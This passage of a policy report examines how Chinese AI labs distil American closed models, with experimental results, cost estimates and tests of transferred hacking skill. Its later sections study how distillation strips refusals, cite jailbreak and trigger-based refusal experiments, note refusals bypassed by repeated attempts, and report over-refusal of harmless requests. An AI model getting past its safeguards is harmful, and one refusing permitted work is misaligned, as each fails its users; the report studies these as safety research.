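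Uren thinks action against named companies is more promising, but doubts that Washington will risk its trade relationship with China. In mid-June, Reuters reported that the administration had been about to blacklist more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, but had held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Sobolik takes a hawkish position in *America's NIMBY Problem*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had proposed treating distillation as a breach of terms and settling it in court, but Sobolik argues that one-off cases are not enough to counter a programme backed by Xi Jinping.

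Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, questions the aim of stopping distillation as well as the will to do it. Chinese cities subsidise AI firms' computing, and Beijing's Yizhuang zone repays 40 percent of the cost on domestic chips and 30 percent on others. A firm that loses access to Claude still has a strong incentive to acquire the same abilities by other means, many of them legal. In Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, the investor Kevin Xu expects that ending distillation would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies with their own data.

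Fedasiuk promised only that exclusion would raise the cost of distillation and reduce its scale, and it may be having some of that effect. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, writes that Reuters reported in late November that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Moonshot had lost access to the models it preferred, or at least found them harder to reach, but it continued distilling.

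## How much capability passes through outputs

What Moonshot loses by changing teachers depends on how much of a student's ability comes from the teacher at all. People who want to stop distillation put the share high, and people who would punish only the fraud put it low. Experiments can answer part of this, because several groups have trained students openly and published the scores. A convenient measure is the share of the gap between student and teacher that the training closes:

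share closed = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

A student that rises from 20 to 27 under a teacher that scores 31 has closed 7 of 11 points, or 64%.

### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023, many developers thought that open models would soon match ChatGPT by training on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using student models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. They trained the students on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. In a blind comparison on 255 new prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

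On benchmarks of knowledge, factual recall and programming, the same students scored no better than before, and sometimes worse. The crowd workers had mostly been judging style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the 13-billion-parameter model also gave a list 13% of the time before training on ChatGPT's outputs and 81% of the time after training on the full 150 million tokens. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt was a list 83% of the time. One student answered a question about a reinforcement learning technique with an overview, a list and a summary in ChatGPT's style, but every part of the explanation was wrong.

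In a narrower experiment in the same paper, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs resembling one factual benchmark, Natural Questions. Training on those pairs raised the largest student's score on the benchmark from 20 to 27, compared with ChatGPT's 31. Training on the broad conversations lowered it from 20 to 15. So even the weak students of 2023 could learn a particular skill fairly well if the distiller asked for it directly. For general ability, Gudibande and colleagues found that a better base model helped far more than additional imitation data.

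### Reasoning traces in 2025

DeepSeek reported a much stronger result in January 2025. It trained six Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from R1, using only fine-tuning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself.

DeepSeek also trained the base version of the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning and no teacher. Over more than 10,000 steps, the model wrote more than 5 million answers and learned from which ones were correct. It reached 47.0% on AIME. The distilled student also beat it on graduate-level science questions (62.1% against 55.0%) and programming problems (57.2% against 40.2%). The comparison excludes the cost of training R1, so it shows only that distillation is the cheaper way to improve a small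 model once someone has paid for a good large one.

Distillation can work with far fewer examples. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 difficult questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and answer for each. They discarded badly formatted examples and questions that smaller models could already solve, then sampled 1,000 of the rest across 50 subjects. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on those 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips and raised its AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Making the model keep working during use, past the point where it would have stopped, raised the score to 56.7%. Gemini scored 60.0%.

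The table applies the measure above to these experiments. It uses the 50.0% figure for s1 because the extra points came from the trick, not from Gemini.

| Student and training data | Test | Before | After | Teacher | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, broad ChatGPT conversations | Natural Questions | 20 | 15 | 31 | −45% |
| LLaMA 13B, 6,000 narrow examples | Natural Questions | 20 | 27 | 31 | 64% |
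| Qwen 32B, 1,000 Gemini traces | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 70% |
| Qwen 32B, 800,000 R1 examples | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 86% |
| Qwen 32B, 800,000 R1 examples | Graduate-level science | 49.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 58% |

These percentages are rough. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. The starting scores in the last two rows are for the instruction-tuned Qwen model that Muennighoff and colleagues tested, but DeepSeek started from the base version. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, which is probably the subject where distillation works best.

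### Why reasoning changed the result

The student models of 2023 lacked factual knowledge. A small model that has never been trained on the name of a film's director can't learn it from conversations about other films, so these models learned a confident tone instead. By 2025, student models were larger and had been trained on trillions of tokens, including a lot of mathematics. They had most of the knowledge needed for competition problems but tended to answer too quickly. Training on reasoning traces teaches a model to try an approach, check it and start again, and the model can use this method on problems that weren't in its training data.

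The s1 experiment's training data supports this explanation. By the researchers' own grading, only 53.6% of the 1,000 Gemini solutions were correct, and they deliberately kept the wrong ones to capture the process of reasoning. If the student had mainly been learning facts, a training set that was nearly half wrong should have hurt it badly. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also concludes, from the small number of examples, that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained weights.

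If a base model already has an ability, training on a teacher's outputs is only one way to bring it out. DeepSeek trained the 671-billion-parameter V3 base model by reinforcement learning with no reasoning examples, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, within two points of the finished R1. However, V3's web data contained answers by OpenAI models, so some of its latent ability may have come from other models. DeepSeek therefore repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Alibaba had released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It reached 22.3%, against 7.9% for the version Alibaba had tuned in the ordinary way.

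That is a real gain, but a similar 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 reached 55.5%. Small models gain much more from a teacher than from their own trial and error, and the largest models can do well without one. This matters for the dispute because the most impressive distillation experiments use students of 32 billion parameters or fewer, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The 86% in the table does not measure the share of K3's ability that came from Claude.

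### Size, and the wrong teacher

Among DeepSeek's Qwen students, AIME scores rise steadily with size:

| Student | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 |

The smallest student scores well above GPT-4o on competition mathematics but well below it on science, which depends more on stored knowledge. All four students learned from the same teacher and examples, so the differences in their scores come from the students themselves.

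Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the effect of size more systematically. In ordinary training, the loss of a model with N parameters after D tokens of text follows a formula of this kind:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

E is the part of the loss that training cannot remove, and researchers fit the other constants to experiments. Larger models and more text both reduce the loss, with diminishing returns. Busbridge and colleagues fitted a similar law for distillation, using students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters trained on up to 512 billion tokens. In their law, the student's loss depends on its own size, the amount of text and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size and length of training affect the student's loss only by changing the teacher's loss.

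"Distillation Scaling Laws" reports that distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of computing power, after which ordinary training catches up. That amount grows with the size of the student. Distillation also saves computing power only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, since training a teacher for a single student uses more than it saves. A laboratory that buys answers from Claude meets this condition because Anthropic has already trained Claude.

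A better teacher can also produce a worse student. As the teacher's predictions improve, they become harder for a small student to match, and past some point the student stops benefiting. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. Their students learned from the teacher's full probabilities on ordinary web text, so a buyer of Claude's reasoning traces can't use their scaling law to predict the benefit. But developers who train on teachers' text have a similar problem. Lambert writes that the leading open projects have had great trouble switching to the strongest available teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising model. Losing access to Claude may therefore matter less to Moonshot than the ranking of the models would suggest.

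### What the distiller has to ask for

A distiller gets answers only to the questions it sends. In the s1 experiment, choosing the 1,000 questions at random, only for variety, or only for the length of their traces lowered AIME scores by about 30% on average compared with careful selection. Training on all 59,000 questions gave no substantial gain over the 1,000 carefully selected ones. Lambert says that finding the prompts is now often the hardest part of building a training set, and that typical sets contain around a million prompts.

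The skill spreads somewhat beyond the training questions. Most of the s1 pool was mathematics, yet the student's score on graduate-level science rose from 49.0% to 56.6% without the trick. This gain is useful but much smaller than the one in mathematics.

A teacher model is most valuable in a field that is new to the student's developer. Lambert's example is CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics on which American laboratories are far ahead. A laboratory with few good solutions of its own could write some prompts and buy answers from a leading model to get started. Agent work was similar in early 2026, when Interconnects described Claude Opus 4.6 as better than any other model at finding its way through long tasks. Records of a teacher's completed sessions would let a developer skip many slow attempts of its own. DeepSeek had hardly used reinforcement learning for software engineering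 because each attempt took so long to evaluate, and R1 improved little on V3 on those tasks. Lambert expected Claude's advantage as a teacher of agents to fade within months as other models caught up, as had already happened in mathematics.

Providers can withhold reasoning traces, which Lambert considers a serious obstacle because answers alone are very hard to train on. But *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that student models can still improve substantially when the provider hides the traces. A distiller can also use a different teacher model whose traces are visible. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recounts that after R1's release, the s1 researchers replaced their Gemini traces with R1's and got a better student. R1, an open Chinese model, could by then supply the training traces that had come from Gemini, a closed American model, a few weeks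 earlier.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Gudibande and colleagues thought that a student trained only by imitation is roughly limited by its teacher, and the scores in the first table are consistent with that. But developers rarely stop at imitation. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on its distilled students, but said that adding it could substantially raise their performance. With reinforcement learning, a student that can already solve some problems can learn from its own successes, including on problems the teacher would fail.

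Students have outperformed their teachers in other ways too. In the experiments on scaling laws, some students reached a lower loss than a weak teacher. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from unreleased versions of Opus. A developer can also combine teachers. The American agencies accuse Chinese firms of trying to take the best features of each American model, and a student that learned programming from one and mathematics from another could beat either overall.

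It would therefore be wrong to assume that distillation keeps Chinese models permanently behind. However, a student passes its teacher only with reinforcement learning, a better base model or other data, all of which its developer has to supply. The newest methods raise that requirement. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token of it, which corrects the student's own mistakes. The standard form needs the teacher's probabilities, so a developer can use it with its own models or with open-weight ones but not with Claude or GPT. (The text-only substitutes described in the first section try to get around this.)

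### What 151 million exchanges would cost

The price of the outputs gives another view of what distillation is worth. An estimate for the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba needs several assumptions:

- Each exchange produced 2,000 output tokens. This is a guess.
- Every request went to Claude Opus 4.8, which cost $25 per million output tokens according to Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026). Anthropic says that only one distillation case involved its more expensive Fable or Mythos-class models, so an Opus price is reasonable.
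- Alibaba paid the list price.
- The text of the requests cost nothing.

The exchanges then come to 151 million × 2,000, or about 302 billion tokens. At $25 per million, they cost about $7.6 million. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Changed assumption | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 302 billion | $7.6 million |
| Half-price batch processing | 302 billion | $3.8 million |
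| Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15 per million | 302 billion | $4.5 million |
| Grey-market discount of 70 to 90% | 302 billion | $0.8 to 2.3 million |
| Fable 5.1, at $50 per million | 302 billion | $15 million |
| 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion | $38 to 94 million |

The Fable price comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and is only an upper bound on the rate. The last row uses the length Lambert assumed for the February campaigns. Requests would add $1.5 million if they were as long as the answers, and more in agent sessions, where the software resends the history at every turn.

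DeepSeek put the cost of V3's official training run at $5.6 million. The later stages that produced R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or about $294,000 at the firm's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. On the central estimate, Alibaba's exchanges would have cost a third more than the V3 run and about 26 times as much as the R1 stages, but less than one percent of the billions that a current frontier model reportedly costs to train. These comparisons aren't quite fair, because a distiller has to pay for a training run as well as the outputs.

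Fine-tuning a model also doesn't require 302 billion tokens. Interconnects puts the figure at 20 billion for Olmo 3, an open American model, and describes ten times that as reasonable. A million prompts with answers of 8,000 tokens each would cost $200,000 at the Opus price. If Alibaba collected most of its exchanges for training rather than for its engineers' own work, it either discarded the great majority of them or used them in an earlier, larger stage of training.

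The calculation also bears on the agencies' complaint that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure omits the cost of distilled data. In February Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. Even at 25,000 tokens each, those would have cost less than $100,000. Including that amount would barely change the figure, though DeepSeek may have used other American models much more heavily. A distiller saves the cost of developing the teacher, which Anthropic spreads over all its customers.

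### Distillation's share of Chinese progress

In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese firms' development. In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, a US official called distillation the main cause of the narrowing gap and two other people called it one factor among several, but none of them gave figures. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the American disclosures don't measure distillation's role.

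The agencies' inference from scale is weak, because the alleged volumes don't match the quality of the models. Anthropic's counts cover different periods, so they are easier to compare as daily averages: about 1.6 million exchanges for Alibaba, 860,000 for DeepSeek, 250,000 for Moonshot and 200,000 for Zhipu. Moonshot had less than a sixth of Alibaba's traffic, yet it made Kimi K3, the leading Chinese model in the Special Competitive Studies Project's comparison. In February MiniMax's count was nearly four times Moonshot's, and it didn't overtake Moonshot either.

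Distillation may still be important despite this mismatch. The counts leave out GPT, Gemini and Grok, and they include customer requests that the firms may never have trained on. Some of Moonshot's exchanges came after K3's launch. The s1 experiment showed that 1,000 good examples can work as well as 59,000, so a skilled laboratory could gain a lot from modest traffic. Interconnects calls quantity a crude measure for this reason, and adds that outputs from a particular teacher sometimes make a student worse. But a laboratory's skill in choosing and using the examples didn't come from Claude.

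DeepSeek's stage-by-stage results for R1 give a better idea of where a teacher helps. Examples taught the model how to present its work, while it learned to solve problems through reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning alone, the model solved 77.9% of AIME problems but followed detailed instructions only 46.6% of the time. DeepSeek then started again from the base model and trained it on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. Instruction-following rose to 71.7%, but the AIME score fell to 59.0%. More reinforcement learning raised the AIME score to 74.0%.

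That pattern suggests that distillation matters most where no program can check an answer. DeepSeek says that it is difficult to build a reliable reward for tasks such as writing, and that it relied on human annotation for them. A closed model could supply the examples instead. The agencies list legal work and creative writing among the things DeepSeek took from American models, which fits this well, although they also say that the firm targeted reasoning. Examples of legal work and creative writing could make a model much more pleasant and useful without accounting for its performance in mathematics or programming.

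Beren, who works at the American AI company Zyphra, and Lambert both give reinforcement learning more of the credit. Beren points out that each laboratory must work out for itself how to build varied tasks and check answers reliably, which are the usual difficulties of reinforcement learning. Lambert says distillation has become less important as reinforcement learning has grown. Contrary to the agencies, he thinks Fable 5 probably had no influence on Kimi K3. The R1 results support both men's view on mathematics. Their employers have distilled other companies' models, so neither man is disinterested, but both know the work at first hand.

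Beren also considers what Chinese laboratories would do if they lost access to American models. They could hire human experts to write worked solutions. American companies already pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars for this material. China has plenty of such experts, and Beren thinks the laboratories use American models mainly because people are slower, more expensive and harder to manage. A laboratory could also have its own model attempt each problem many times and train on the correct attempts, but this takes more computing power, which Chinese firms are short of.

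The two sides may therefore be measuring different things. Suppose a laboratory takes 80% of its fine-tuning examples from Claude and could produce equally good ones itself in four months (both figures are invented). An American official could fairly call Claude the core of that laboratory's fine-tuning, and its engineers would also be right to say that losing Claude would delay them by four months. The delay is the more useful figure for an originating state deciding how strictly to guard its firms' outputs. Beren and Fedasiuk both expect it to be modest, but neither they nor the American agencies have published an estimate.

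## Whether weapons-relevant skills and safeguards pass to the student

A ban on weapons assistance concerns a small set of skills, and distillers have reportedly not asked closed models for any of them directly. A student model could learn to program well without learning to attack networks, or it could learn both from the same data. Whether it agrees to help an attacker depends separately on its safeguards.

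The evidence is best for hacking, because a program can check whether an attack worked. Nobody can safely test a chemical or biological weapon that way, so evaluators rely on exam questions, written answers and small trials.

### The measured lag in hacking

In July 2026, AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated that open-weight models lag closed models by four to seven months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months. AISI measures the lag by finding closed models that scored about the same as an open model and counting the months between their release dates.

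It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding flaws in software or breaking cryptography. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight normally need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier.

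The second test used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks from first foothold to final step. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also can't always tell whether a model lacks the hacking skill for a step or has lost track of a long task.

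The published range therefore describes GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was already behind the best closed models at hacking. But a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

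AISI says the lag in July did not predict whether open models would match the large jump Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Two Moonshot models are early evidence on that question.

### Kimi K3's weak score

AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested the first of these, Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Their main test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and gives credit for each stage from triggering a flaw to running the attacker's code. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average for the leading American models as 76.2%. On average, those models reached the last stage on 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 reached it on none.

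On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help once somebody has given it access.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes switched off the American models' service-level safeguards to measure what the models could do, but those safeguards are on for ordinary customers. An attacker who downloads K3 therefore gets roughly the 32% the institutes measured, while one who subscribes to an American model should get much less than 76%.

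The Decoder suggests that distillation explains the low score. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent work, it would have collected few answers about advanced attacks, because Anthropic's filters block them. K3 would then match American models on ordinary benchmarks but not on exploits. This fits the finding that a student model learns best what the distiller asks the teacher for.

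But K3's scores don't require that explanation. Exploits are hard, and a model that is somewhat behind on everything will fail most visibly on the hardest tests. Earlier models show the same pattern, according to scores that CAISI published with its assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, one of K3's predecessors:

| Test (score in %) | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek R1 | R1, May 2025 update |
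|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: Cybench | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 16.7 | 35.5 |
| Hacking: CVE-Bench | 65.6 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 26.7 | 36.0 |
| Software engineering: SWE-Bench Verified | 63.0 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 25.4 | 44.6 |
| General knowledge: MMLU-Pro | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 87.5 | 89.0 |

Kimi K2 Thinking scored within a point of GPT-5 on general knowledge but more than 33 points lower on the Cybench hacking test. These models all score about the same on the general-knowledge test, so the near-tie is weak evidence that K2 had caught up. OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, was also close to GPT-5 on knowledge and far behind on both hacking tests, even though OpenAI could have trained it on unfiltered GPT output. A low hacking score can therefore have causes other than blocked answers, such as a smaller model or a developer's choice not to train for hacking.

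The two R1 columns also show how quickly hacking skill can change. DeepSeek's May 2025 update more than doubled the model's Cybench score and raised its software engineering score by 19 points, which is consistent with hacking and programming drawing on much the same knowledge.

### What Moonshot removed

K3's weakness lasted about three months, until Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. A post on Moonshot's Kimi website describes the new model as K3 with substantially more computing power spent on post-training, the training stages after pre-training. Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking skill before publishing the weights.

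*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports Moonshot's finding that the model's ability to exploit flaws rose steadily as post-training increased. Moonshot said it traced this to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It said it removed both and kept the general programming tasks. Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, although the security tasks were evidently added by someone.

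Moonshot then compared the filtered model with a version trained without the filtering, a comparison that developers seldom publish. It used its own benchmark of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A model passed a task if it gained control of the program within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores of two other models on the same benchmark. The last column is an inference from the four percentages, each of which equals a whole number of tasks out of 21.

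| Model | Tasks solved | If the benchmark had 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| K3.1 Pro as released, with security data removed | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

Without the removal, K3.1 Pro gained 57.2 points over K3. With it, the model still gained 47.7, so the filter took away only about a sixth of the improvement. If there were 21 tasks, that sixth was two tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. (The benchmark could also have had 42 tasks, or another multiple of 21.)

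When a provider blocks questions about hacking, a distiller gets programming answers but not attacks. Moonshot similarly removed the attacks from its own data and kept the programming, yet the resulting model, K3, still solved four-fifths of the tasks. Blocking dangerous answers may therefore do little to keep hacking skill out of a student model that learns a great deal of programming. The comparison isn't exact, because K3's pre-training data presumably also contained security text, and a filter applied later could not remove what the model had already learned.

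K3.1 Pro's improvement also suggests that a student model can gain skills its teacher refuses to demonstrate. Moonshot attributes the gain to its own mid-training data and reinforcement learning. It does not say whether an American model wrote any of that data, and a teacher could have contributed ordinary programming examples or tasks. But blocked answers about exploits are unlikely to have produced the gain.

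AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as aiming "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot added that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

AISI's own test supports the second statement fairly well. AISI ran K3.1 Pro on three new ranges with stronger security measures than its earlier ones. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Neither model completed the hardest range. The two releases were about four months apart, or five counting to the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights in November, and AISI says the lag has "broadly held".

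AISI did not test an unfiltered version, so its result does not measure the effect of the removal. The filtered model was still about as good at these attacks as the best closed models of June. The July warning that open models might not repeat the spring's jump is out of date.

Moonshot's rule also differs from a weapons-assistance ban because it compares each release with what is already available, so the permitted level of skill rises whenever a competitor publishes something stronger. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash had already scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro. A ban on helping with serious cyberattacks sets a fixed limit, which a model can exceed even if it is less capable than every closed rival.

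### Chemistry and biology

The hacking results do not apply to biology or chemistry, as AISI says of its own estimate. Training on programming answers is also less likely to help a student model in those fields than in hacking.

However, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) report in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that even harmless-looking outputs from a safeguarded closed model can raise an open model's harmful chemistry skill, closing about 40% of the gap to an unrestricted closed model. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which has an interest in the subject. They also measured skill by rating written answers, and making a weapon takes more than a good written answer.

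Tests of released models measure what a model can do, but not where it learned to do it. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If that finding is correct, the lag in biology is similar to the lag in hacking, but the finding comes from one organisation's test of one model.

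OpenAI ran a more demanding test in August 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss. It trained the model further to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, because an attacker with the weights could do the same. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had placed below its threshold for high risk. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open models. The result was reassuring at the time, but o3 is a weak standard for judging the open models of late 2026. The method is still useful, because testing a model only as released can miss what a determined user could get out of it.

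Meta made a similar comparison for its open Code World Model. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) states that the model performed no better than Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss and Llama 4 Maverick on chemical and biological tests, and concludes that publishing it is unlikely to add catastrophic risk. This reasoning is sound for one more model of the same strength, but it does not show that the models already available are harmless.

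Trials with people test more directly whether a model helps someone do something they otherwise couldn't. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a biology trial that the American company Reflection ran for its open-weight model Beam. The trial had 20 participants and found no material uplift from either Beam or Kimi K3. A trial that small can miss a large effect. Suppose, in an invented example, that six of ten people finish the task with a model and three of ten finish it without one. The success rate has doubled, but if the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time.

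None of these tests shows that distillation has passed a biological skill to an open model. The chemistry experiment shows that this kind of transfer is possible, and the others show that open models have come close to closed ones on written tests.

### Whether refusals survive

Distillers collect few refusals, as noted earlier, so a student would have to pick up its teacher's refusal training from ordinary answers.

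An experiment with small models isolates the effect. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers to refuse whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger and to behave normally otherwise. The teachers refused 99% to 100% of triggered prompts. The researchers then trained students on the teachers' answers to ordinary prompts and tested them with the trigger:

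| What the students learned from | Average refusal rate on triggered prompts |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before distillation) | 0.75% |
| The teacher's text | 1.12% |
| The teacher's full probabilities | 57.5% |

Students trained on the teacher's text acquired almost none of its refusal behaviour, while those trained on its full probabilities acquired more than half. The probabilities presumably show a slight leaning towards refusal even when the teacher goes on to answer, and a sampled answer doesn't record it. Customers of Claude and GPT get only text, the form that passed on almost no refusal behaviour. The same text did pass on knowledge, raising students' scores on a graduate-level science test by almost 5 points on average, although the researchers had trained those teachers on the test's own questions. The experiment used an artificial trigger rather than requests about nerve agents, and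 its models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, but the mechanism should apply to both kinds of refusal.

A teacher's general attitude to harm seems to pass to a student more easily than its refusals do. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of a Qwen teacher, one inclined to avoid harming people and the other to accept harm when it helped complete a task. They trained students on both teachers' answers to ordinary science questions, keeping only correct answers with no safety content. In scenarios where completing a task would put someone at risk, a small Qwen student avoided the harmful choice in 59% of cases after learning from the careful teacher and in 31% after learning from the careless one. Further safety training raised the rate for the careless teacher's students but did not fully close the gap.

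Tang and Yen found no such pattern in how often students complied with plainly harmful requests. But the two teachers complied at almost the same rate, so there was hardly any difference for the students to inherit, and the result doesn't show that refusals fail to transfer. Still, a student's careful handling of workplace dilemmas gives little protection against a user who simply asks for help with an attack.

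Distillation can also damage refusals that the student already had. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers trains the student to answer, and the data contains no examples of declining. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that several model families became more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests, even though they had learned only harmless tasks. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports a similar effect in medical models.

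Training a student on its teacher's refusals does not always make it safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes students that became more likely to give harmful answers to jailbreak prompts after such training. The suggested explanation is that the students copied the wording of the refusals without learning what made the requests harmful.

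*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones and found that the losses are uneven. In one privacy attack, the distilled models leaked information 50% of the time, against 97% for the ordinary models. But they also refused 32% of harmless ethics questions, against about 0.5% for the ordinary models, so they had not inherited their teacher's judgement about what to refuse.

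DeepSeek's models are the clearest case outside the laboratory. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek trained R1 using reinforcement learning with a safety reward based on 106,000 prompts, but documented no such stage for the smaller models it distilled from R1. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found those smaller models less safe than the ones DeepSeek had started from. After the researchers gave them safety training, some were safer than before distillation, with no notable loss in reasoning.

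Distilled models commonly lose their safeguards, but a developer can restore them, so whether a released model refuses depends mainly on whether its developer made the effort. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusals. Reflection put more work into safety training, and its model Beam declines or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but also fails to comply with 18.5% of harmless ones.

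Refusals in an open-weight model protect against casual misuse and help anyone who offers the model as a service, but they do not stop someone who has the weights and is willing to remove the refusals. A state worried about determined attackers should therefore pay more attention to whether the student model acquires weapons-relevant skills than to whether it acquires refusals.

### What would show that distillation was the cause

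Open-weight models' lag behind closed models in hacking shortened between 2025 and 2026, while Anthropic's counts of suspicious exchanges rose. These trends do not show that distillation shortened the lag. Open-weight developers also spent more on reinforcement learning in those years, learned from each other's published methods and hired better engineers, and any of these would shorten it.

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5, but that is not evidence that Moonshot copied Mythos 5. Anthropic's September report described only one attempt to distill its most capable class of models, and Zhipu abandoned that attempt. Moonshot might have used such a model later, or learned a great deal from weaker ones.

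The comparison CNAS described, between the same base model trained with and without distilled data, needs one refinement. The copy without the teacher's answers should learn instead from replacement data of the kind a laboratory could produce itself, for example its own model's correct solutions to the same problems. Evaluators would then give both copies the same tests of hacking, chemistry and biology. The teacher's contribution is

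effect = score with teacher data − score with replacement data

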